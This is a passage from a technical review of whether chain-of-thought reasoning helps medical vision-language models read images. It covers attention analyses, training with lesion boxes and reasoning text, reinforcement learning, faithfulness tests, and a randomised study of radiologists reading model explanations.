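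The accuracy difference amounts to 14 patients. If reasoning switched 30 to 50% of the diagnoses from right to wrong or wrong to right, that difference is between two and three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the fading attention caused the loss of accuracy, since long reasoning could cause both.

Other results from the same study suggest that attention to the right place is not enough for a correct diagnosis. Qwen3.5-9B gave more attention to slices containing the tumour than to other slices, whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. InternVL3.5-8B hardly distinguished the tumour slices from the others and gave much of its attention to the opening slices, yet it also benefited from receiving the scans one after the other.

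By contrast, *Step-CoT* (2026) presents seven heat maps from a model trained on stepwise medical reasoning. The highlighted area narrows from the whole image to the lesion as the steps proceed. The paper calls this direct evidence of reasoning guided by the image, but a published illustration doesn't show how often the narrowing occurs or whether the answer depends on the highlighted area.

### Checking attention against edited images

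Attention weights are correlational, so they do not reliably show how much each image patch contributed to the answer. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well heat maps identify the evidence a model used.

The researchers began with yes/no questions about findings, such as pleural effusions, that experts had boxed on chest radiographs, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly. They then used image-editing software to remove the finding from the box, and kept a question only if the model's answer changed. Next, they edited the rest of the film instead, and kept the question only if the answer stayed the same. They could be fairly confident that the model's answers to the remaining questions depended on the boxed area.

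Plain attention maps often missed the visual evidence. When models answered directly, the maps' mean overlap with the correct box (IoU) was 16%, 7% and 14% on the three datasets. Adjusting the threshold that turns a heat map into a box raised the average from 14% to 25%, still too low to be reliable. Ten other methods also failed to identify the evidence consistently, and many did worse on step-by-step reasoning than on direct answers.

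Low alignment in VGMED may therefore partly reflect the weakness of attention maps as a measure, although Liu and colleagues chose their layers more carefully and adjusted each map for where the model attends when it merely describes the image. The questions that passed the editing test are also an unusual sample, because under direct answering only 2.3% of the original questions passed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B.

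Xiong and colleagues also report that models relied on recognisable parts of the anatomy more consistently when they reasoned step by step. They blacked out one region at a time, such as the left lung, and measured how far the probability of the model's original output fell. If blacking out a region never lowered the probability by more than 25%, they concluded that the model had not relied on any of the regions. This result was much less common when the models reasoned step by step.

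However, the measure favours long outputs because it adds the drops over all the tokens and ignores increases. A one-word answer has to lose 25% of its probability to count, while an average loss of 0.3% per token is enough in a chain of 100 tokens. The result shows that the reasoning text depends on the image to some degree, but not that the final answer depends on the image more than a direct answer would. Measuring only the probability of the final "yes" or "no" would make the comparison fairer.

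### How a model can neglect the image and still depend on it

Models can still depend on the image while they reason, even though they give it little attention. Wu and colleagues found that blurring the image hurt CoT prompting more than direct answering. Pokrywka and colleagues reported that on Polish examination questions that depend mainly on the image, GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning scored 73.6% with the image and 54.3% without it.

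The two kinds of experiment measure different things. Attention late in the chain shows how much the model is then taking directly from the visual tokens. Removing or blurring the image before the model starts also changes everything it writes afterwards. If a model described a radiograph in its first two sentences and then reasoned only from those sentences, its late attention to the image would be zero, but its answer would still depend completely on the image, through the description.

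Earlier work that *ReGround* reviews found that the question's tokens come to act as compressed descriptions of the whole image. A later reasoning step that attends to the question may therefore be using visual information, even though this shows up on a heat map as attention to text.

Fading attention should therefore do little harm when the first reading is correct, because the description already contains what the model needs. It does harm when the first reading is wrong and the model doesn't go back to correct it.

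The effect of brain scan order gives some support to the idea that the first reading influences the diagnosis most. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.4% when it received the contrast scan before the T2 scan, the same as with the contrast scan alone. In the opposite order, it scored 75.6%. Khoramfar and colleagues found that it attended to the second scan in both cases, so it had not ignored the later evidence. The contrast scan alone led the model to diagnose metastasis in most patients, and adding the T2 scan did little to change that. But the difference between the two orders is only ten patients, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.6% in both.

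A more direct test would swap the image after the model has described it. Researchers could give the model its own description of one film and a second film for which the correct answer is the opposite, then let it continue. The later steps would be relying on the text if the answers mostly followed the description, but the model would still be reading the image, however small its attention weights, if they followed the new film. Making a model look again may not be enough to correct a misreading, though. *ReGround* found that the benefit depends largely on how well the model first identifies what went wrong.

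## Models trained to reason, with and without links to image regions

Training changes a model's weights, so it can alter how the encoder turns a scan into visual tokens and which words the language model picks for a finding. In the formula for the CoT effect, training can therefore raise p, the share of images that the model describes correctly. An instruction to think step by step changes only the model's input text and can change p only slightly.

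A gain from training a model to reason is not evidence that CoT prompting helps a model without that training. In *M3CoTBench*, the CoT prompt helped the Qwen3-VL models trained to reason and hurt their Instruct counterparts. Training studies also tend to compare a model trained to write reasoning with one trained to answer directly. This comparison shows whether reasoning text was useful training material, not how CoT prompting affects either model.

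### Four steps from a brain scan to a diagnosis

*S-Chain*, the dataset with reasoning steps in 16 languages, ties each chain of reasoning to marked regions of the image. Its 12,325 images are slices from the brain MRI scans of 64 people. Three doctors chose slices that show the changes of Alzheimer's disease and agreed on four annotations for each:

1. Boxes around the regions that matter, written as coordinates.
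2. A short description of what those regions show, such as a shrunken hippocampus.
3. A grade on a standard scale of tissue loss.
4. A diagnosis of no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

The whole dataset took about 2,100 hours of expert work. The team then fine-tuned vision-language models on the English version. Each model received a slice and the question about the diagnosis, and had to write all four steps in order. If y₁\* to yₙ\* are the tokens of the experts' text, v the visual tokens and x the question, training minimises

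loss = −[log P(y₁\* | v, x) + log P(y₂\* | v, x, y₁\*) + … + log P(yₙ\* | v, x, y₁\*, …, yₙ₋₁\*)]

A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. During training, the model predicts each token from the experts' earlier tokens. It therefore practises diagnosis only after correct boxes and descriptions, but in use it has to continue from its own output, which may contain errors.

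For comparison, the team trained the same models on the diagnosis alone. The table shows their accuracy on 1,542 test slices. Always giving the most common diagnosis would score 36.4%.

| Model | Kind | Trained on diagnosis only (%) | Trained on all four steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | Medical | 45.9 | 59.4 | +13.5 |
| ExGra-Med | Medical | 49.4 | 60.4 | +11.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 46.8 | 55.7 | +8.9 |
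| Qwen2.5-VL | General | 50.5 | 55.0 | +4.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | General | 50.5 | 53.4 | +2.9 |

Giving the diagnosis-only models relevant passages from the medical literature helped less, by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

All five models gained, but the 1,542 test slices come from only nine patients, or about 171 slices each on average. ExGra-Med's gain of 11.0 points amounts to 170 slices. Slices of one brain look alike, so a model could gain that much by changing its diagnosis of a single patient. The agreement between models doesn't rule this out, because they all diagnosed the same nine people. The team also trained the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL at five times the learning rate and for six passes through the data instead of three, which could account for its 4.5-point gain without any help from the reasoning.

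The team also trained models on reasoning that GPT-4.1 had written after receiving the image, the question and the correct diagnosis. Models trained on the experts' steps scored 4 to 5 points higher. GPT-4.1 often put its boxes in the wrong place or left them out, and ExGra-Med learned to do the same. Its boxes had a mean IoU of 0.04 after training on GPT-4.1's reasoning and 0.25 after training on the experts'. For one slice, GPT-4.1 described a mass pressing on the left frontal part of the brain, where the doctors had seen only a widened fissure. The instructions may have encouraged such invented findings, since they included "Recognize the disease area" and then referred to "this lesion", even when the diagnosis was no dementia.

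Even so, training on this flawed text seems to have worked better than training on the diagnosis alone. If the 4-to-5-point difference holds for ExGra-Med, training on GPT-4.1's reasoning raised that model's accuracy by 6 or 7 points.

### Boxes, text or extra labels

To find out how much the boxes contribute, the *S-Chain* team trained ExGra-Med on two altered versions of the data.

| Training text for ExGra-Med | Accuracy (%) |
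|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 49.4 |
| Description, grade and diagnosis, without boxes | 44.4 |
| The same, with boxes taken from other images | 55.4 |
| The same, with the correct boxes | 60.4 |

Most of the improvement came from having any boxes at all, although the team concludes that accurate boxes are critical. Boxes from the wrong images added 11.0 points, and correcting them added another 5.0. The wrong boxes may have helped because the brain occupies much the same part of every scan, so a box drawn for one patient can fall near the right structure in another. Writing the coordinates also gives the model more tokens, and so more passes through the network, before it describes anything. With only nine test patients, the gain could also be due to chance. The text without boxes did worse than the diagnosis alone, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that written reasoning helps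 by itself.

A second experiment supplied correct steps to the trained ExGra-Med at test time. Correct box coordinates written as text raised its accuracy from 60% to about 62%, while drawing the boxes on the image instead raised it to 73%. With both the correct coordinates and the experts' description, accuracy reached 99%.

In the notation of the break-even formula, a is about 0.99, so nearly all the errors arise before the reasoning starts. If a wrong description still leads to the right diagnosis 20% of the time, an accuracy of 60.4% implies that the model describes (0.604 − 0.20)/(0.99 − 0.20), or 51%, of the slices correctly. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that medical reasoning usually fails when the model puts the image into words. However, the pattern may be stronger in this dataset than elsewhere. Some patients have different diagnoses on different slices, which suggests that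 the labels follow the visible tissue loss in each slice. If so, describing the tissue loss would be almost the same as giving the diagnosis.

In *V2T-CoT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added regions and reasoning text separately. They trained a detector on SLAKE's boxes and used it to propose regions in other datasets. Their model computes attention over the proposed region and over the whole image, then mixes the two. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the reasoning for a training set of about 39,000 questions. The table gives accuracy on closed-ended questions and recall on open-ended ones, in per cent.

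| Added to training | VQA-RAD, closed | SLAKE, closed | PathVQA, closed | VQA-RAD, open | SLAKE, open | PathVQA, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.8 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 82.7 | 29.8 |
| Reasoning text | 82.3 | 86.5 | 90.8 | 58.7 | 83.2 | 31.6 |
| Regions | 83.3 | 87.0 | 91.3 | 59.5 | 80.2 | 29.7 |
| Both | 84.9 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 60.4 | 84.1 | 31.6 |

The text helped a little on open-ended questions and had mixed effects on closed-ended ones. Using both additions gave the best results in every column, but the margins are small. On VQA-RAD's closed-ended questions, using both scored 1.0 point higher than using neither, a difference of fewer than five questions.

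The quality of the regions mattered more. With a weaker detector, the full model scored 77.6% on VQA-RAD and 82.8% on SLAKE, lower than the version with reasoning text and no regions. Bad regions therefore reduced accuracy here, whereas in *S-Chain* they seemed to help. The difference may lie in how each model uses the regions. *V2T-CoT* steers attention towards the region, so a wrong region draws attention away from the evidence, whereas a wrong coordinate written as text, as in *S-Chain*, is easier to ignore.

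*MedCLM* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) generates training text from boxes that radiologists had already drawn around lesions for other purposes. Software outlines the organs in each image and assigns each lesion to the organ whose outline has the highest IoU with the lesion's box. A medical vision-language model then turns a sentence such as "There is a nodule in the lung" into a question, an answer and short reasoning text. The IoU rule can pick the wrong organ. For example, a 100-pixel nodule box that lies entirely inside a 10,000-pixel lung has an IoU of 0.01 with the lung. If the box also overlaps 20 pixels of a 200-pixel rib, its IoU with the rib is 20/280, or 0.07, and the training text will place the nodule in the rib.

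Training gets harder in stages. The model first sees images with the boxes drawn on them. Later the boxes are removed, but the loss still penalises attention outside the areas they marked. An optional last stage trains on answers alone. Across VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PMC-VQA, naming the organ in the training text added 0.8 to 2.3 points, and the stage with hidden boxes added 1.1 to 1.9. The answers-only stage added 0.2 and 0.3 points on SLAKE's two kinds of question but lowered scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points on the other benchmarks. The gain from naming the organ suggests that the content of the text matters. But all of these versions learned from reasoning text, so the ablations can't show whether training on reasoning text works better than training on answers alone.

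*Step-CoT* has reasoning steps but no bounding boxes. It breaks the reading of each of 10,068 chest radiographs into seven multiple-choice questions. The first is whether the lungs have abnormal density. The next five cover the abnormality's distribution, pattern, location, margins and secondary effects, and the last is which of nine diagnoses applies. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, extracted the answers from the radiologists' reports.

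Six image classifiers gained 3.8 to 9.3 points in diagnostic accuracy when they were trained on the intermediate answers as well as the diagnosis. These networks select labels rather than write text, so the gain is evidence for the value of extra labels more than of written reasoning. The gain may also overstate what the networks learned about disease, because more than half of the radiographs are normal. A program that always answered "normal" would get every normal film right and every other film wrong, for an average sensitivity of 11.1% across the nine classes. Three of the six networks trained with the intermediate labels had sensitivities between 10.1% and 12.0%.

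A test on 985 images from another collection avoids that problem because every image shows one of eight diseases. On this test, the intermediate labels raised accuracy by 5.2 to 7.3 points, from baselines of 26% to 34%. This is better evidence that learning to answer the smaller questions helps with diagnosis.

The team's own network passes information from each question to the next through a memory. Removing the memory cut its diagnostic accuracy from 78.3% to 65.5%, although the network still learned all seven labels. Linking the steps seems to matter, at least in a network designed to link them. The labels may be unreliable, since a clinician who answered the first question for 200 radiographs agreed with them only 72.1% of the time.

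### Keeping the ability to point

Training on short answers can destroy an ability that benchmark scores don't measure. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 questions and answers from VQA-RAD and SLAKE. One version learned only the answers. Another also practised drawing boxes, but with boxes shuffled between images, so that it could learn the format and nothing about location. A third version practised with 1,391 correct boxes, about 15% of its training examples. Here are the results beside those of the original model:

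| Version | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 (%) | SLAKE, closed (%) | SLAKE, open (%) | VQA-RAD, closed (%) | VQA-RAD, open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.11 | 4.1 | 64.6 | 37.2 | 66.2 | 38.1 |
| Answers only | no boxes | 0.0 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 66.6 | 29.0 |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.02 | 0.2 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 67.2 | 29.7 |
| Answers and correct boxes | 0.39 | 40.2 | 78.4 | 83.0 | 65.2 | 29.0 |

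The version trained on answers alone produced no usable box in 418 requests. When asked for coordinates, it replied with phrases such as "Left Lung", and a second training run had the same result. Training with shuffled boxes restored the box format but not accurate placement. Training with the correct boxes restored both, and the model scored well above GPT-5.5's mean IoU of 0.24. Nearly half of the localization test images had also appeared in training, but the model's mean IoU on the rest was still 0.36.

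Accuracy on SLAKE held up when boxes were added. On VQA-RAD's open-ended questions, all three trained versions lost 8 or 9 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to a training set dominated by SLAKE and its style of answer. The boxes did not cause it, since the answers-only version lost as much as the others.

Better localization did not clearly improve the answers, either. Models trained with correct boxes scored 2.7 points higher than those trained with shuffled boxes on SLAKE's open-ended questions and 1.3 points lower on its closed-ended ones. Two runs of the answers-only version differed by 3.0 points on both question types, more than either of those differences. But the models learned boxes and answers as separate tasks and wrote no reasoning, so the text they answered from never included a box. In *S-Chain*, the model writes the box first and the diagnosis depends on it.

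A similar loss may explain why Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B did so badly at localization. Training on many short medical answers could have weakened an ability their base models had.

### Rewarding the right answer

Supervised training needs someone to write the reasoning. Reinforcement learning can do without it, because the model writes its own reasoning and a program rewards it for reaching the right answer. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R1*, used a common form of this called group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model writes several responses. Each response earns one point for the right option letter and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in their marked places. The program then compares each response with the others:

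advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four responses all have the right format and only one has the right answer letter, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct response, including its reasoning, more likely and the other responses less likely. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

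The program doesn't check the reasoning. In one published example, a model is given a CT scan of the abdomen and four options: pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract) and osteoporosis. The model writes that the abnormality is "not immediately clear", adds that a large dense mass in the lower right abdomen could suggest stones, and chooses urolithiasis, which earns the full reward. But a model could reach the same answer by identifying the scan as an abdomen and choosing the option that fits best.

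To test whether the reasoning helped, Lai and colleagues trained a second version that had to output only the answer letter and got no accuracy reward if it wrote anything else. Both versions started from Qwen2-VL-2B and used 88,996 OmniMedVQA questions about eight types of image. They trained a separate model on each type and tested it on all eight. The table shows the eight models' average accuracy on each type of test image.

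| Test images | With reasoning (%) | Without reasoning (%) | Without minus with (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 66.3 | 72.2 | +5.9 |
| Retinal OCT scans | 72.0 | 76.6 | +4.6 |
| Retinal photographs | 71.2 | 75.1 | +3.9 |
| Microscopy | 70.8 | 74.1 | +3.3 |
| MRI | 71.7 | 74.4 | +2.7 |
| Skin photographs | 72.3 | 74.7 | +2.4 |
| X-ray | 77.7 | 78.4 | +0.6 |
| Ultrasound | 57.3 | 54.4 | −2.9 |
| Mean | 69.9 | 72.5 | +2.6 |

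The version without reasoning was more accurate on every type of image except ultrasound. It also did better in 50 of the 64 combinations of training and test image types, including all eight in which the two types matched. Lai and colleagues report that the reasoning version improved on the untrained model by 29.94%. The version without reasoning scored 2.6 points higher than the reasoning version.

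They suggest that a model without medical examples to learn from falls back on habits of reasoning from general images, which fit medical images badly. A simpler explanation may be that most OmniMedVQA questions are about what an image shows, and the theory predicts that reasoning adds little to such questions. Learning may also be easier when the response is a single letter, because with reasoning the same reward applies to a long passage of text, much of which may not have affected the answer. The model has only two billion parameters, and a larger one might reason well enough to benefit on harder cases.

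Some evidence on harder cases comes from eye disease. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Ophthalmic AI*, a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied prompts, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on retinal images and on published case reports that combine images with a patient's history. They compared several training recipes:

| Training | Retinal photographs | Fluorescein angiograms | OCT scans | Case reports | Mean |
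|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 11.2 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.3 | 20.0 | 32.3 | 3.3 | 23.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8 | 43.8 | 43.3 | 17.1 | 40.0 |
| Reasoning text, then reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 52.4 | 48.3 | 23.7 | 46.0 |

Training the model on written reasoning first raised the mean score by 6.0 points. Some of the gain on case reports could be stylistic, because those scores measure how closely the wording matches the reference. The reasoning text also added 20,308 training examples. For the simpler questions, one model described each image, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of reasoning from the description. The team kept the chains that ended in the right answer, and another model then rated their quality.

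The reward required every version trained with reinforcement learning to write reasoning. The experiment suggests that good examples make reinforcement learning work better, but unlike Lai and colleagues' experiment, it did not include a version trained without reasoning. Such a version might have done as well on the simple questions and worse on the case reports, which need more inference.

The same study raises doubts about how well such training carries over to new questions. The Med-R1 model trained on retinal photographs scored 92.4% on such images in its original benchmark, OmniMedVQA, but 38.2% and 35.8% on two sets of single-answer questions in *Bridging the Gap in Ophthalmic AI*. The model trained on OCT scans fell from 99.2% to 28.9% and 26.9%. The new questions are harder because they draw on a larger pool of possible diagnoses, but GPT-4o scored 59.5% and 62.1% on the retinal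 photographs without special training. Much of what Med-R1 learned was apparently specific to OmniMedVQA.

### More effort on hard radiology cases

Developers of general reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, on a far larger scale, and some let the user choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Changing this setting doesn't change the weights, so comparing effort levels isolates the effect of reasoning better than any comparison of training methods. It still doesn't measure the CoT effect, because a model on low effort also reasons.

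Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, collected 50 hard cases, each a single X-ray, CT or MRI image with one clear diagnosis. Reverse image searches found no copies in public datasets. The prompt asked only for the most specific diagnosis, and experts gave half a mark for partly correct answers. Four radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. In their reasoning modes, GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. The trainees' scores for the three types of image, between 53% and 58%, are inconsistent with their overall 45%, but the trainees did better than every model on either figure.

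The team also ran GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found little difference. At low effort it scored 25%. The cases are spot diagnoses, which a radiologist makes largely by recognising a pattern, so extra reasoning helps little.

The test was also too small to rule out a useful gain. If two effort levels led to different marks on 30% of the cases, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 8 percentage points. Datta and colleagues also list an output limit of 512 tokens. If that limit covered the hidden reasoning, high effort could not have produced much more of it than low effort.

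Reasoning also added little on image questions in two larger tests of newer OpenAI models, one of ChatGPT-5.5 on Gu and colleagues' retinal cases and the other of GPT-5.6-sol on the Polish examinations.

### Tools that take a second look

A model that reasons for longer still uses the same visual tokens, but a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image gives it new ones. In Gemma 3, for example, an area of 224 by 224 pixels in the resized image corresponds to 16 visual tokens. If a tool crops that area from the original file and enlarges it to fill the encoder's input of 896 by 896 pixels, the area corresponds to 256 tokens. The enlarged crop adds detail only if the original image is larger than that input.

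o3, one of the models tested on Radiology's Last Exam, can enlarge parts of an image. It scored 23%, so having this tool isn't enough to make a model good at these cases. There was no run with the tool turned off, so it is unclear whether zooming helped. Zooming differs from the cropping that lowered accuracy on SLAKE because the model also keeps the whole image, but it still has to choose the right place to enlarge.

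A system can also use a second look at the image to check its reasoning text. *MedVCTP* does this without training any model. Encoders first extract visual concepts from the whole image and its regions, and a language model reasons from them to an answer. A network called CLIP then scores how well the reasoning matches the image, and the system revises the reasoning if the match is poor. On SLAKE, the system reached 85.8%, which the paper reports as a 19.4% improvement over versions without the CLIP check. Each revision also gives the system another attempt at the question, so a fair control would revise the answer equally often without consulting the image.

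## Whether the reasoning text is true, faithful and useful to clinicians

CoT prompting might be worth using even if it never raised accuracy, because a doctor can check written reasoning more easily than a bare "yes". In a statement from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich radiologist Boj Hoppe argues that physicians have to see the grounds for a diagnosis and where it is uncertain. Reasoning text can serve this purpose only if its steps are true, they reflect what produced the answer, and reading them improves the doctor's decision. A model can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

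### Scoring the steps

For *M3CoTBench*, Jiang and colleagues compared each model's steps with a reference of up to four: the type of examination, the key visible features, the conclusion and, for some questions, further analysis such as a cause or treatment. Precision is the share of the model's steps that match the reference. Recall is the share of the reference steps that the model covers. The F1 score combines them:

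F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference for a chest film has three steps: the image is an X-ray, the heart fills more than half the width of the chest, and the diagnosis is an enlarged heart. A model writes four steps. It correctly identifies the image as an X-ray and describes the wide heart, then reports fluid that isn't there and diagnoses a pleural effusion. Its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 57%, although the diagnosis is wrong.

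| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-30B | 63.3 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 60.8 |
| Lingshu-32B | 65.7 | 53.8 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 48.3 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| HealthGPT-3.8B | 47.3 | 24.8 | 32.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 36.3 | 26.3 | 30.5 |

The 18 models' precision ranged from 30.5% to 66.1%. About one in three steps from Lingshu-32B, which had the highest precision, didn't match the reference. Some unmatched steps may be true observations or background facts that the reference leaves out, so the share of unmatched steps isn't an error rate.

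Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead may come partly from how the team built the reference steps. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them, given the correct answer, and medical students and experts then corrected the drafts. The reference may therefore describe images the way Gemini does, which would raise Gemini's score. GPT-4o also did the grading, only once, and no person checked its grades.

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to rate reasoning from humans and newer models about 300 chest radiographs, half of them normal, without telling the raters who or what had written it. For factual accuracy, reasoning that radiologists had dictated averaged 4.88 out of 5. GPT 5.2 averaged 4.19, MedGemma 1.5 was just behind it at 4.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average of the three models, 3.83. The human texts were transcribed speech from the team's own dataset,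 so their style may have revealed their source.

Reasoning text can also be true but have little to do with the patient, because a model can write correct facts about a disease without having seen any sign of it. When *OpenMedReason* replaced the images with blank ones, scores for medical knowledge fell by 19% to 26%, while scores for perception and rationale fell by 32% to 76%.

### Misreadings that later steps defended

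Jiang and colleagues show two cases in which a model was right with direct answering and wrong with CoT prompting. In one, the question was whether a blood cell was a lymphocyte. The cell was an eosinophil, a different white blood cell, with a two-lobed nucleus and many pinkish-orange granules. Under CoT prompting, Qwen3-VL-Instruct-30B began by describing a large round nucleus, scant pale cytoplasm and no visible granules. These are textbook features of a lymphocyte, so the question may have suggested them.

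The model then listed the features of lymphocytes, matched them to its description and went through four other cell types. It correctly listed two-lobed nuclei and large granules as features of eosinophils, and ruled out eosinophils because its description had neither. The model was comparing textbook facts with its own false description, although the text looks like a careful check.

In the other case, MedGemma-27B had to choose the treatment for an eye shown in a photograph. The eye had anterior uveitis, an inflammation at the front of the eye. With direct answering, the model correctly chose steroid and dilating drops. With CoT prompting, it wrote that the angle between the iris and the cornea "seems narrow" and that a white spot might be a sign of inflammation. Later it wrote that the image "strongly suggests a narrow angle", although it had no new evidence. It diagnosed angle-closure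 glaucoma, rejected the drops because dilating the pupil can bring on an attack in that disease, and chose laser treatment.

The warning about dilating drops would be sound advice for a patient with that kind of glaucoma. The reasoning text also listed steroids as the main treatment if inflammation had closed the angle, but it didn't return to the possible sign of inflammation described earlier.

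Both cases fit Wu and colleagues' view that the problem starts when a model puts the image into words. Jiang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failure, so the cases don't show how often it happens. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) also lists reasoning that reinforces a visual misunderstanding as one of the main patterns of failure, along with correct answers supported by incorrect logic.

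### Whether the text carries the answer

Reasoning text can be true in every sentence and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a chest film shows a collapsed lung and the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A model might diagnose the collapse from the tube but write that a thin line marks the edge of the lung, because it has learned how radiologists justify this diagnosis. A radiologist who checks will see the line and agree. But the model may miss the collapse in the next patient, who has the same line but no tube yet.

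This hardly matters for the patient with the tube, because a visible lung edge supports the diagnosis however the model reached it, but it does matter when a doctor uses the reasoning to judge which other patients the model will diagnose correctly.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether a model's answer follows its reasoning text. LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B each wrote short reasoning and an answer for 1,000 VQA-RAD questions. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail, such as the side, size or presence of a finding, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. The researchers replaced the model's own reasoning with the altered text and had the model write only the answer.

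On closed-ended questions, LLaVA-Med's answers followed the edit 73.5% of the time and MedGemma's 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing a clinical fact changed at most 3.3% of answers. The text therefore influences the answer, which is desirable, but a false description will often produce a wrong one. The image did little to prevent this. In a version of the test that presented the edited text as outside evidence, replacing the scan with a grey square raised the share of changed answers by only 2.4 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma.

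These results may not apply to long chains. The reasoning averaged 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and changing "enlarged" to "normal" in such a short text comes close to changing the answer. The test also shows only that altered text can change an answer. The model might have reached its original answer from the image without the reasoning text.

When the side named in the reasoning was changed, such as from left to right, LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match in only 5 of 29 cases, the lowest share for any kind of detail. MedGemma's did so in 18 of 38, also below its overall rate. The samples are small, but a doctor who reads "left" in the reasoning shouldn't assume that the answer depends on it.

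Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 400 questions to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then swapped each image for another from the same benchmark. In 38% to 43% of responses, the model claimed to see something in the original image but gave the same answer after the swap. The team calls this "hallucinated visual reasoning", but the term overstates the result because two scans often have the same correct answer, and about half of balanced yes/no answers would stay the same by chance.

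In a stronger example, a version trained only on text questions answered that the liver was normal on an abdominal CT scan. When the researchers substituted a chest X-ray, it wrote that such an image doesn't show the liver in detail. It then wrote that the liver appeared normal in size and shape, and gave the same answer.

A more precise test is to remove only the finding from the image. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used editing software to erase the lesions from 219 images. Nine commercial models were right on 83% to 89% of the originals and still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the erased versions. They reported a finding on only 9% to 31% of unedited images without lesions, so a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't fully explain the result.

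The lesion did have some influence, since the models withdrew the finding 27 to 47 percentage points more often when the researchers erased it than when they made the same kind of edit elsewhere. Some erasures may have left traces of disease, but on the 20 that specialists accepted, the models still reported the finding 43% of the time. On a separate set of images, the rate was 32% to 42% for three recent models: Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models answered without writing reasoning. To justify still reporting the finding, they would have had to describe a lesion that was gone or rely on something else in the image.

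A model can also find its answer in the wording of the question. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on questions and answers without the images, and it outscored leading vision-language models and radiologists on a chest radiology benchmark. A model's stated confidence doesn't reveal when this has happened. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), average confidence was 87% with the right image and 90% with a random one, even though accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models reading chest radiographs were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the region a radiologist had marked than in correct answers that didn't.

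None of these experiments tests whether the reasoning text mentions what led to the answer. Researchers could start with the setup from Buckley et al., in which an invented colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis. They could ask the model for its reasoning, keep the cases in which the suggestion changed the answer, and count how often the text mentions the colleague.

### Radiologists reading the reasoning

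The most direct evidence on usefulness comes from a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 teaching cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a plain answer with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning.

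The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group working alone, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 19.2. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the plain-answer group (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with a list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's don't clearly support that:

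| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Plain answer (%) | List of diagnoses (%) | Step-by-step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2 | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0 | 63.3 | no cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6 | 80.0 | 30.4 |

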